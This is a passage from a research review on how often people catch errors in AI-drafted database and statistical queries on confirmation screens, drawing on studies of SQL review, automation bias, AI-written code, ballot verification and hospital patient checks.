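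Participants with access to ChatGPT got a correct answer in 23 of 43 attempts, or 53%. GPT-5.4, one of the models they used, fixed the same queries 90% to 100% of the time when the researchers ran it alone. Part of the reason for the gap is that participants often didn't give ChatGPT the whole problem. Of 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL, 33 included neither the task description nor the table structure. Some participants left these out on purpose because they wanted a hint rather than a solution. The comparison therefore shows that access to a model capable of finding the error doesn't guarantee that the user's final query will be right, but it doesn't show that people make a good model worse.

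In eight attempts, ChatGPT proposed a fix before the participant had one, and the participant then decided whether to use it. Judging a proposed fix is much closer to confirming a query than hunting for a bug is. Eight cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but future studies could collect more.

### Rejecting a wrong query described in words

People who cannot read SQL need another description of the query. Berant, Deutch and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts*, tested one with 35 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw 20 trivia questions about Wikipedia tables. Each question came with seven candidate queries, described in stiff but readable English, with the relevant table cells highlighted. The worker had to pick the correct query or answer "None".

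The workers were right 78.4% of the time. A correct query was among the seven candidates in 392 of the 700 cases, and workers found it in 312 of those, or 80%. In the other 308 cases, all seven candidates were wrong. The published totals imply that workers correctly answered "None" in about 237 of them:

(0.784 × 700 − 312) / 308 ≈ 77%

In the remaining 23%, they chose a wrong query. The 77% figure is the nearest thing to a catch rate for people without technical training. Workers who saw only the formal queries, with no explanation, could not identify the correct ones.

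Showing seven candidates side by side makes their differences easy to see. One question asked how many more ships were wrecked in Lake Huron than in Lake Erie. One candidate compared Huron with Erie and another compared Huron with Superior, so even a fairly careless reader would notice that the second lake mattered. A confirmation screen with a single query doesn't provide that contrast. But when all seven candidates were wrong, a worker had seven chances to find one convincing.

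The errors were probably easier to spot than those current models make. For a question about the last year that a football team played in a certain league, one candidate took the earliest year among the rows with the highest value in the cup column, which looks odd even to someone who knows nothing about football. A current model is more likely to make an error that sounds right, such as offering gross output for a question about German manufacturing output. Workers also rarely had to judge unstated assumptions, because the trivia questions left little unsaid. "None" was the right answer in 44% of cases, so workers had good reason to expect wrong queries. For a single statistical query from a good model, 77% is probably too high.

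Two much older systems, both Dutch telephone services for train times, come closer to a list of parameters. Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001) studied them in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*. The services used up to six values: departure station, destination, day, part of the day, time, and whether that time was for departure or arrival. They repeated values back to the caller, either in a direct question or as part of the next question. If the caller gave no day, the services assumed the trip was today, an unstated assumption of the same kind as "Prices: current". The caller had a chance to hear this assumption before the service looked up a train.

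Twenty people made three enquiries with each service. The recordings contain 487 exchanges in which the service checked one or more values. The researchers excluded 44 of these because the caller had accepted a wrong value (by accident or on purpose), the service had interrupted the caller, or the caller had raised a different subject. Of the remaining 443 exchanges, 145 contained a wrong value that the caller had not accepted.

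The paper doesn't break down the 44 exclusions. At worst, all of them were wrong values that callers accepted, which would mean callers missed 44 of 189 wrong read-backs, or 23%. Callers therefore caught at least about 77%, and possibly a good deal more. The figure for the Wikipedia tables is the same only by coincidence, and it is an estimate rather than a minimum.

Callers used similar wording to correct a wrong assumption about the day and a misheard station, but this does not show how often they noticed each kind of error. It is still encouraging that people objected to a value they had never mentioned. They could do so because they knew which day they wanted to travel, whereas far fewer people know whether they want seasonally adjusted data.

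The callers also had good reason to listen, because about a third of the 443 exchanges contained an error. Only 57% of the replies to a wrong direct question included a "no" or something like it. Others repeated the correct information instead, so counting only explicit rejections would have missed many of the errors that callers caught.

### Editable queries in clinical research

Hospitals have a screen much like the statistical confirmation screen. Fang, Idnay and colleagues (2022), in *Combining human and machine intelligence for clinical trial eligibility querying*, describe Criteria2Query 2.0, which turns a clinical trial's written criteria into a query on medical records to find patients who may be eligible. It shows the user the medical concepts it found in the text and the standard term it chose for each. The user can delete, add or change concepts before the query runs.

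Ten research coordinators each tried the system on two trials from a set of five on Alzheimer's disease. The system had recognised roughly 20 to 35 items in each trial, and the coordinators made an average of 9.9 changes per trial, more than half of them deletions. So people will work through a fairly long list of query settings and make many changes, at least when they have just watched a tutorial on editing it and know that someone is evaluating the tool.

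The number of edits doesn't measure how many errors the coordinators caught, because the study had no correct query to compare the results with. Some edits fixed plain mistakes, as when one coordinator restored the drug category after the system had reduced "mood stabilizer" to "mood". Other edits were matters of judgement. One trial excluded patients who could not safely take a certain drug and gave osteoporosis as one possible reason. Some coordinators deleted osteoporosis from the query as too specific, and others kept it. The study also doesn't show how many mistakes remained, so even a count of the useful corrections wouldn't give the share of errors caught.

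Coordinators with more experience made more changes. Only people with less than six months of experience in Alzheimer's research worked on the trial with the fewest changes, which averaged six. Experts may see errors that beginners miss, which would fit the problem of unfamiliar definitions in statistical data, or they may have firmer views on how to run a search. Satisfaction with the query was 4.0 out of 5 before editing and 4.1 afterwards. These results are inconclusive because only ten coordinators finished the tasks and another seven did not.

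There appears to be no published catch rate for clinical query tools either, and EPAM reported none from its evaluation of StatGPT. User confirmation remains a popular idea, and *Know Your Mistakes* (Dey, Sun and colleagues, 2025) mentions it among the remedies researchers have proposed for over-reliance on AI. Its effect on errors in statistical queries is still unknown.

### From SQL to a short list of parameters

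A list of four or five labelled parameters is far easier to read than SQL and requires no training. A country or year that contradicts the question should be easy to notice, much as a wrong station was on the telephone. It also helps that reviewers usually asked the question themselves, whereas participants in the SQL studies checked queries against someone else's question.

Ipeirotis and Zheng's results on easy questions should temper this optimism, because complicated code can't fully explain the errors. These questions involved a single table and basic filters, which is about as close to a simple statistical query as SQL gets. SQL-LLM users answered only 42.5% of them correctly, against 65% for people who wrote their own SQL. The session that timed out accounts for some of those failures, but the figure is still below half without it.

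A short list of labels is easier to read than SQL because it leaves out details, but those details can include the evidence of a mistake. A screen showing "Author name: Adam" would look the same whether the query matched Adam as a first name or anywhere in the name. The SQL at least contained the percent sign.

The two effects combine in a simple way. Let v be the share of wrong queries in which the screen shows the error, and d the share of those visible errors that the reviewer notices. If reviewers can't detect what the screen leaves out, the catch rate is

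c = v × d

If reviewers notice 77% of visible errors, as in the Wikipedia experiment, and the screen shows half of all errors, they catch about 39% of all errors. More careful reading can raise that to 50% at most. To raise it further, the designer has to make more of the errors visible on the screen.

In some systems, v could be very low. In Necula's Eurostat test, more than 80% of the silent errors left after retries were outside the filters, so even a perfect reviewer would have missed them if the screen had listed only the filters. The model in that test wrote whole programs, including its own calculations. A system that only retrieves published series can go wrong in fewer ways outside the parameters, so its v should be higher.

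Nobody seems to have measured how many more errors people miss when a screen hides part of the query, but a similar test has been run on a model. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus judged answers that another system had drawn from a database on solar cells. Without the SQL, Claude Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers. When it could see the SQL and the rows the query returned, it still accepted 26.0%. The errors it now caught included text filters that matched too much, as in the Adam query. A person who doesn't know SQL would gain little from seeing the code, so most users would need a fuller description in words instead.

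As a rough judgement, a reviewer who expects errors might catch three quarters or more of the parameters that flatly contradict their request. The best support for this is the telephone study, which concerned facts that every caller knew. The SQL results suggest that the rate is much lower for an indicator with a familiar name but an unfamiliar definition, though no experiment has measured it. Before approval, reviewers catch almost none of the errors that the screen doesn't show.

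Seeded errors, planted on purpose to test whether reviewers notice them, are the obvious way to replace these guesses with data, but the results may overstate how well reviewers do. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes an automated checker that decides whether to withhold an answer from the user. In one test, eight kinds of error were planted in correct answers. Where the errors were meant for the parts of the checker that relied on a language model's judgement, those parts led it to withhold 70% to 90% of the answers. The checker withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the text-to-SQL model had produced itself.

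Some of the higher figure didn't reflect detection, because the checker had already withheld about a third to two fifths of the same answers before the errors were planted. The gap between planted and real errors may be smaller for people. But a planted "France" in a question about Germany is much easier to notice than most mistakes a current model makes, so a test built from such errors would make almost any confirmation screen look good.

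## What reviewers check and why they approve wrong parameters

Reviewers miss errors that the screen leaves out, but they also approve wrong parameters that it shows. The usual explanation is automation bias, but some reviewers skip a check because they have sensibly decided to spend their time on something else, and others check quite hard but look at the wrong things.

### Automation bias and complacency

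*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two problems that earlier work had mostly treated separately. Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works, and it occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias concerns systems that give advice. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't point it out, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice.

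A query assistant can cause errors of both omission and commission. If it never mentions price basis, the user may not think about it, which is an error of omission. If the screen shows "Prices: current" and the user approves it despite wanting real growth, that is an error of commission.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and argue that attention is central to both. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. If the same is true of query screens, adding "Please check these settings carefully" will achieve little. Their review predates language models, though, and approving a single query is different from monitoring instruments as a pilot does.

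A good record also makes people less watchful. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. A query assistant will often show its strengths first, since people presumably start with simple questions.

More recent evidence suggests that the strength of automation bias depends on the situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with AI tools but seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine asked online workers with no stake in the task to judge, for example, whether a criminal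 would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave experts a task from their own field. Three other studies that gave experts such a task found some bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker.

This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey, who conclude that experts are susceptible, but not that they are as susceptible as everyone else. It also suggests that many participants in such experiments had little reason to review the advice properly. Someone who needs the German manufacturing figure has a reason to review it but may know little about statistics, and so doesn't closely resemble either group.

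Experts can miss errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

### When it makes sense not to check

Checking takes time, and if errors are rare or harmless, that time can cost more than the errors would. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, turns this trade-off into a formula. Suppose that an error takes κ minutes to find on average, R minutes to fix, and c minutes of someone's time later if it gets through. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of wrong drafts, q, is above

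q† = κ / (c − R)

and the best time to spend checking each draft is then

V = κ ln(q / q†)

The formula assumes that each minute of reading is less likely to turn up an error than the minute before. The reviewer should stop when further reading would take more time than it is expected to save.

In an invented example, a wrong parameter takes half a minute to find and a minute to fix, while a wrong figure in a report takes 30 minutes to correct. q† is then 0.5 / 29, or 1.7%. If the model gets 20% of queries wrong, the reviewer should spend about 74 seconds on each one. If the user only wants a rough idea and a wrong answer would lose them two minutes, q† rises to 50%, and approving every query unread makes sense.

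A better model may save time without making the results more accurate. If the error rate falls from 20% to 5%, the best reading time in the first example drops to 32 seconds. The share of all queries that are wrong but approved stays at 1.7%, because the reviewer checks less.

A reviewer who trusts the model too much can spend the same amount of time checking. If they think the model is wrong 5% of the time when the true rate is 20%, they will also stop after 32 seconds, but 6.9% of all queries will be wrong and still be approved. A quick approval therefore doesn't prove automation bias. Lijo makes this point about an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants used AI on a task chosen because the AI handled it badly. They were faster than consultants without AI and 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may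 have seen little reason to check carefully in an experiment, and the published data don't show which.

The formula also gives the number of queries a user would have to check, without finding an error, to justify no longer checking. For 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1.7%, that number is about 170, and few people are likely to check that many before they stop.

Lijo tested the effect of over-trust only on an AI reviewer, which compared AI-written briefs with company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafter made errors one-tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. This result matches the theory's prediction, but it is not direct evidence about people.

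Interviews suggest that people sometimes decide not to check and sometimes stop checking without noticing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*. Several said they checked less when the stakes were low or time was short. One knew they were skipping checks and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said they might not notice doing so when busy. Some only realised they had stopped checking after something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

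### Where programmers stopped checking

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python. In each of six short tasks, participants read a description of a function and asked an AI coding agent to write it. They could then inspect the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent questions. They also had to run a set of automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

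The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, a planted error that the checks did not detect. A silent defect is similar to a silent error in a query.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate varied greatly between defects. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing function that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes. A different set of defects could easily have produced a very different average.

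The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| How the attempt ended | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

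Adding the four failed repairs to the 28 successful ones gives 32 defects noticed out of 71, or 45%. This figure is better to compare with a catch rate for queries, because changing a wrong parameter is usually much easier than repairing code.

Participants missed the other 39 defects, but in 33 of those cases they had done more than the compulsory checks, so laziness is a poor explanation for most of the misses. In the billing task, neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal the missing refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero, but to think of that test, a participant had to ask what the supplied example left out. Asking the agent to "check" its own code also counted as a general check, and it let people feel they had verified the code without deciding what might be wrong with it.

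Knowledge of the subject seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no apparent difference. For statistical queries, knowing how national accounts work would presumably help more than experience with the assistant.

#### Confidence and time

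After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained, they gave a 4 or a 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first three tasks, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the last three). Reviewers' answers to an "Are you sure?" question on a confirmation screen would therefore reveal little about whether the query was right.

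Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other. People who generally rated themselves highly were not measurably more thorough than others.

Tasks with a resolved defect took an average of 10.8 minutes, against 5.8 for those with an unresolved one. The longer time includes fixing the defect and testing the code again, so the difference doesn't show that slower reviewers catch more. In Ipeirotis and Zheng's SQL experiment, wrong answers took longer than correct ones, probably because people got stuck. A long review can therefore mean that the reviewer has found a problem or is confused.

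Pauses may be a better sign than activity that a reviewer will catch a defect. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed a silent defect and 43% when they missed it, which could reflect careful reading. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished the two outcomes.

#### The effect of feedback and visible failures

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. After seeing their results, they fixed 51% in the next round. They went beyond the compulsory checks about equally often in both rounds (about 92% and 91%), but they recognised the defect more often in the second. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect a trap.

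Every participant received feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The result is still more encouraging than Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusions about training and practice, but the improvement came within a single session, just after participants had learned that some errors were hidden.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a task that had failed the checks, but one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The 24 cases came from 12 people and the 11 from only six, and the two groups worked on partly different tasks. The difference was only just significant in the main statistical test (p = 0.046), although it remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

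Fading alertness can't easily explain a rate as low as 9%. Participants who faced the silent defect before the visible failure in the same round fixed 39%, so the rate should have returned to about that level if the effect of the failure had worn off. The published totals are also inconsistent. The paper reports that participants fixed 40% of the 35 silent defects that came after a visible failure, which is 14, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing case belongs to the smaller group, its rate is 18% instead of 9%. A visible error may well sharpen attention, but this comparison is too small to show how long the effect lasts.

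The setting differed from a statistical query in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Four of the six tasks began with faulty code, which gave participants more reason to be suspicious than a good query model would. But participants hadn't set the requirements themselves, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

### Looking for evidence after seeing the answer

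People can also research a question at length and become more convinced of a wrong answer. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what a person already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how it affects people judging a language model's answers when they know the model is usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions covering contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants gave an answer and a probability, talked to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and then could revise their answer. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

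Before the conversation, 55% of participants' answers were right, and afterwards 71% were. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better by copying its first answer every time. They moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong, so they weren't simply deferring to it. They ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model's first answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model's later messages supported the right answer. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in what the model said or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. A parameter list gives a reviewer much less evidence of an error, because "Prices: current" doesn't contradict anything else on the screen.

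Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. Reading them made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but those participants did better when the model's first answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

The second study gave people more time and access to the internet. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, a participant gave an initial probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, gave a new probability, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 also wrote a list of points to research, which half the participants received. Its answers were again right 75% of the time.

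The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than the model. On average, the online research made people more confident in the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. This also happened among the last 39 participants, who were offered $15 for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. One of their examples is a model-generated explanation of a Lojban sentence, phrase by phrase. A reader could confirm several phrases without testing the one the answer depends on. A list of parameters could easily mislead people in the same way. A user who confirms that the country, industry and starting year are right may feel that the whole query is right, even though those parameters don't show whether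 the price basis is correct.

The results don't prove that confirmation bias was the cause, because the questions were hard and some of the material people found online may have been misleading. An experiment could separate these explanations by having some people do the research before they see the model's answer. Ten people in the study worked without any AI, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others did very badly. Ten people are too few to show whether seeing the answer first does harm, but their results make the question worth testing.

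### The effort of correcting an error

Approving a query may take one click, while changing a parameter can mean searching a long code list. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of imbalance by asking 2,784 people to check suggested carbon dioxide emissions figures against tables from company reports, a task fairly close to checking official statistics. Requiring some participants to correct any figure they marked as wrong made them more likely to accept wrong figures.

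Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic factors did. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked automation. The researchers measured these attitudes in a separate survey a week before the task, to reduce the risk that the questions would influence the work. The result is a correlation, so making users more sceptical might not make them better reviewers.

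A performance bonus had no consistent effect. This result and those from Recchia and colleagues cast some doubt on the idea that people miss errors mainly because experiments give them no incentive to be careful. Needing the right figure for one's own work may be a stronger incentive than a bonus, but neither study tested that.

### How analysts check an AI's work

Professional analysts tend to check what the AI did before they look at the data. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 employees of a large software company review AI-generated analyses. The participants could see a plain-language explanation, the code, the original data and the intermediate tables. Of 52 reviews, 41 began with the AI's procedure. Participants often turned to the data only after something in the procedure made them suspicious.

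Reading the procedure helped people catch some errors, such as steps in the wrong order, but it also reassured them. One analyst was reassured that the AI's steps were "exactly what I would have done". Another doubted a wrong result at first, but accepted it after comparing the explanation and code with the data. A third used the AI's explanation to work out what the result should look like, then approved a wrong result because it matched.

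The question in that last review was how many items customers had bought in November and later returned. The AI counted the total quantity returned, but the person asking wanted the number of different products. Much as with "output" in the German manufacturing question, the AI chose a reasonable meaning for an ambiguous word, and a reviewer who adopts the same meaning will find nothing wrong.

The AI's analysis contained an error in 39 of the 52 reviews. Participants noticed a possible problem in 34 reviews, so they suspected nothing in at least five of the wrong analyses. They may have missed more, because some of the 34 may have involved correct analyses. The tutorial included an error to make participants watchful, so they may have been more careful than usual. Gu and colleagues designed the study to observe how people check, not to estimate a catch rate. The AI was an early version of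 ChatGPT's data analysis tool.

These analysts could follow up a suspicion by looking at the tables, adding up a column or comparing a result with common sense. A user who confirms a query before retrieval and sees only its parameters can't make these checks. They have to judge the procedure without a result, such as a growth rate of 40%, that might make them suspicious.

### When errors become rare

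People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in visual search. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the same problem in data labelling, where people looking for a rare type of blood cell become more inclined to say it isn't there. Adding reviewers may not solve this, because people who see the same low rate of errors tend to miss the same cases.

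For query assistants, this would reduce the benefit of a better model. Suppose the share of wrong queries falls from 20% to 5%, and the catch rate falls with it from 75% to 40%. The share of all queries that are wrong and get through would then fall from 5% to 3%. The model would make a quarter as many errors, but users would still receive 60% as many wrong figures. These catch rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how the prevalence effect applies to query parameters.

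Reviewers with a lower catch rate may still be behaving rationally. In Lijo's model, even a well-informed reviewer spends less time checking as errors become rarer. Checking less becomes a problem if attention falls further than the error rate justifies, or if a few of the remaining errors are very harmful.

### What a reviewer of query parameters will probably check

No experiment seems to have recorded which lines of a statistical query people check. Evidence from other tasks suggests people mostly check the terms they typed and skip what the model added, but this is an inference.

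In the German manufacturing query, reviewers will probably look at the country, the industry and "Indicator: Output", and approve all three because they match the question. In "Period: 2015 to 2025", the user gave the start date and the model added the end date, so a reviewer who recognises 2015 may pay little attention to 2025.

Price basis, seasonal adjustment and frequency take longer to check because the question doesn't mention them, so κ in Lijo's formula is much larger for these lines. Even a sensible reviewer with half a minute would therefore start with the terms they typed. Automation bias would have the same effect, since a user who trusts the assistant will assume it had good reasons for its additions.

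The programmers who reran the supplied example behaved roughly this way, confirming what the task gave them without testing what it left out. The analysts who felt reassured when the AI's steps matched their own are weaker evidence, because many of them also examined details of the code and data.

Two findings count against a simple version of this inference. Callers to the Dutch train services objected to wrong assumptions about the day of travel. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so they were not simply reacting to what was on the page. People can check something they never asked for if they already know what it should be, as a physician knows what a message to a patient should include. An economist who works with national accounts may well check the price basis first, while a journalist on a deadline may never check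 it.

If the inference holds for most users, they will focus on the lines where a good model is least likely to be wrong. Models rarely misread a word like "Germany", and the wrong filters that Lageweg and colleagues found probably include many choices that a user would never have thought to specify. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors in the terms the user typed and 20% of errors in what the model added. If the errors are split evenly between the two, the reviewer catches 50% of them overall. If a better model removes most of the errors in typed terms, so that additions account for 90% of the remaining errors, the catch rate falls to 26%, even though the reviewer checks just as carefully.

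## Evidence from voting machines, hospital orders and data entry

Polling places have long had voters review their choices before casting a ballot, and hospitals have had doctors confirm the patient's name before ordering a drug. Researchers have measured how many errors these checks catch by altering ballots on purpose and randomly assigning doctors to different checks. Such measurements are still missing for database queries.

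### How many voters notice a changed ballot

In *The Usability of Electronic Voting Machines and How Votes Can Be Changed*, Everett (2007) used a voting machine that listed the voter's choices on a review screen before the vote became final. In one experiment, the machine added two or eight contests to the list, or removed them, without telling the voter, and 17 of 53 voters (32%) noticed. In another, it switched one, two or eight of the voter's choices to a different candidate or to "None", and 37 of 100 voters noticed. These figures may be too high, because Everett asked voters whether they had noticed only after telling them that the machine had changed their choices.

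In the second experiment, 95% of voters said they had checked their ballot somewhat or very carefully. More than half of all the voters therefore missed the changes despite saying they had checked.

Larger changes were not much easier to spot. In the first experiment, the detection rate was 32% whether two or eight contests were changed. In the second, it rose from 29% with one switched vote to 44% with eight, a difference that could be due to chance.

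A written list of candidates, known as a slate, helped most. Everett told some voters whom to vote for and let them keep the list. Of these voters, 52% noticed the changes in the first experiment and 60% in the second, compared with 12% and 18% of those who chose for themselves. The voters who chose for themselves picked from invented candidates, so they had to remember unfamiliar names. Real voters know their candidates better, so a slate would probably help them less.

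Voters are no better at catching errors on paper. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020), in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, set up a realistic polling place at two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. A ballot-marking device lets a voter choose candidates on a screen and then prints the official ballot on paper. The researchers reprogrammed real voting machines so that the screen was accurate but every printout had one of its 13 contests wrong. An observer noted whether each of the 241 voters looked at the printout for at least two seconds.

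| What the poll workers did | Voters | Looked at the printout | Reported the error to a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| Put a sign above the ballot scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| Reminded voters at check-in to review the ballot | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| Said, after printing, that the paper was the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| Asked, after printing, whether the voter had reviewed each selection | 31 | 39% | 13% |
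| Gave out a slate and said the paper was the official record | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| Gave out a slate and asked whether the voter had reviewed each selection | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The reminder that the paper was the official record got 23 of 25 voters to look at it, but only four reported the error. The count was also four in the exit survey, so reluctance to complain doesn't explain the gap. Two seconds is only a glance, and some of the 23 may not have read all 13 lines.

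The sign and the early reminder made no measurable difference, and 11 of the 30 voters in the sign group never noticed the sign. Many voters may have felt they had finished by the time they had the printout. When a poll worker asked about reviewing it, one voter replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right."

Reports rose by a statistically significant amount only when voters got both the slate and the question, and just 21 people were in that group. Bernhard and colleagues had drawn up the slate at random, so voters had to search for unfamiliar names and may have taken more care than usual. Still, the slate seems to have given voters something to compare the printout with. Across the two slate groups, 19 of the 26 people (73%) who followed the slate exactly noticed the error, but only one of the eight who departed from it did.

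Voters were also more likely to notice a change near the top of the ballot, which listed the contests for governor and senator. Among the 91 voters who had no help, five of the 37 with an error in the first five contests identified it on the exit survey, compared with two of the other 54. These numbers are small, and the experiment can't separate the effect of a contest's position from that of its importance. A query screen would probably also put the more important fields first, with the country at the top and seasonal adjustment further down.

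### Looking at a ballot and finding the error

A voter can miss a change by never looking, or by looking and seeing nothing wrong. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, measured the two separately. In their mock election, 108 people voted on ballots with five or 40 contests and then received altered printouts. Only 25 people (23%) examined the printout, but 19 of those 25 (76%) found at least one change. The overall rate is the product of the two:

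0.231 × 0.76 ≈ 0.176

So 17.6% of voters caught a change. The same split applies to d, the share of visible errors that a query reviewer notices. If e is the share of reviewers who read the relevant line, and n is the share of those readers who recognise the error, then d = e × n. The catch rate becomes

c = v × e × n

where v is still the share of wrong queries in which the screen shows the error. With the voters' figures and a screen that shows half of all errors, reviewers would catch about 9%.

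Reminders on the screen and from poll workers raised the share of voters who looked at their printouts from 2% to 44%. Voters were also more likely to examine a short ballot (33%) than a long one (14%), which is encouraging for query screens because they usually have only a few lines. Unlike voters, who can drop a printout into the box unread, query users can't skip the screen, but they can still click "approve" without reading it.

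Kortum and colleagues conclude that people can detect changes if they look, and that officials should focus on getting them to look. The Ann Arbor results are evidence against this conclusion. Of the voters there who heard that the paper was the official record and then looked at it, only about one in six reported the error, far below the 76% that Kortum and colleagues found.

The slate probably explains much of the difference. Everyone in the experiment by Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore had one, and 18 of the 21 Ann Arbor voters who had both a slate and the spoken question reported the error. Some altered ballots in the Kortum experiment also had 40% of the choices wrong, which gave voters more chances to find an error.

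In a follow-up experiment that removed nearly every obstacle to catching errors, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (*Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, 2022) gave 64 people a slate and told them to mark any differences between their votes and the printout. Participants made four errors in 1,440 contests, missing three changes and raising one false alarm. The published accuracy of 99.8% includes unaltered contests, so it isn't a catch rate. If the groups were equal in size, the researchers had altered 224 contests, and participants caught 221 of them, or 99%.

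They spent an average of 57 seconds on a ballot with five contests, or about 11 seconds a line. Voters in a real election seem to spend far less. In a study of a working polling place by DeMillo, Kadel and Marks, described in Appel's *Why Voters Should Mark Ballots by Hand*, half the voters didn't inspect their printouts, and the others looked at a ballot with 18 contests for an average of 3.9 seconds. Almost anyone who has two lists and takes the time can compare them easily, but few people do it without being told to.

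An election can also tolerate a lower catch rate than a query tool. If several voters report the same machine, officials can take it out of service and protect later voters. A wrong query usually affects one person, who gets a wrong figure unless they notice the error themselves.

### Confirming a patient's identity

The voters in these experiments were looking for machine errors. NIST (2023), the US standards agency, points out in a literature review that a printed ballot also lets voters catch their own mistakes. Hospital clinicians make a similar mistake when they open the wrong patient's record and order a drug or test there.

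Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, compared two checks meant to stop clinicians from placing orders for the wrong patient. The randomised trial included 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions, and a third group had no check. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, which summarises the work of Adelman's group, one check displayed the patient's name, gender and age, and the clinician clicked once to confirm them. The other blocked the order screen until the clinician typed in the patient's initials, gender and age.

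Confirming with a click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and re-entry reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). This is the best evidence that re-entering a value can prevent more errors than approving it. It comes from ordinary hospital work, where clinicians had real patients and many other tasks.

Wrong-patient orders were also rare. Columbia University reports 58 per 100,000 orders, so clinicians who went through the check nearly always had the right record open. Re-entry still helped despite the prevalence effect. It depends less on the clinician suspecting that something is wrong.

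The trial counted errors indirectly, by looking for cases in which a clinician placed an order, quickly cancelled it, and then placed it for a different patient. When Adelman and colleagues investigated 223 such events, 170 (76%) were real wrong-patient orders. The method misses every error the clinician never noticed. If a check made clinicians so confident that they stopped catching their remaining mistakes, the count would fall even though patients were no safer.

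#### Typing or pausing

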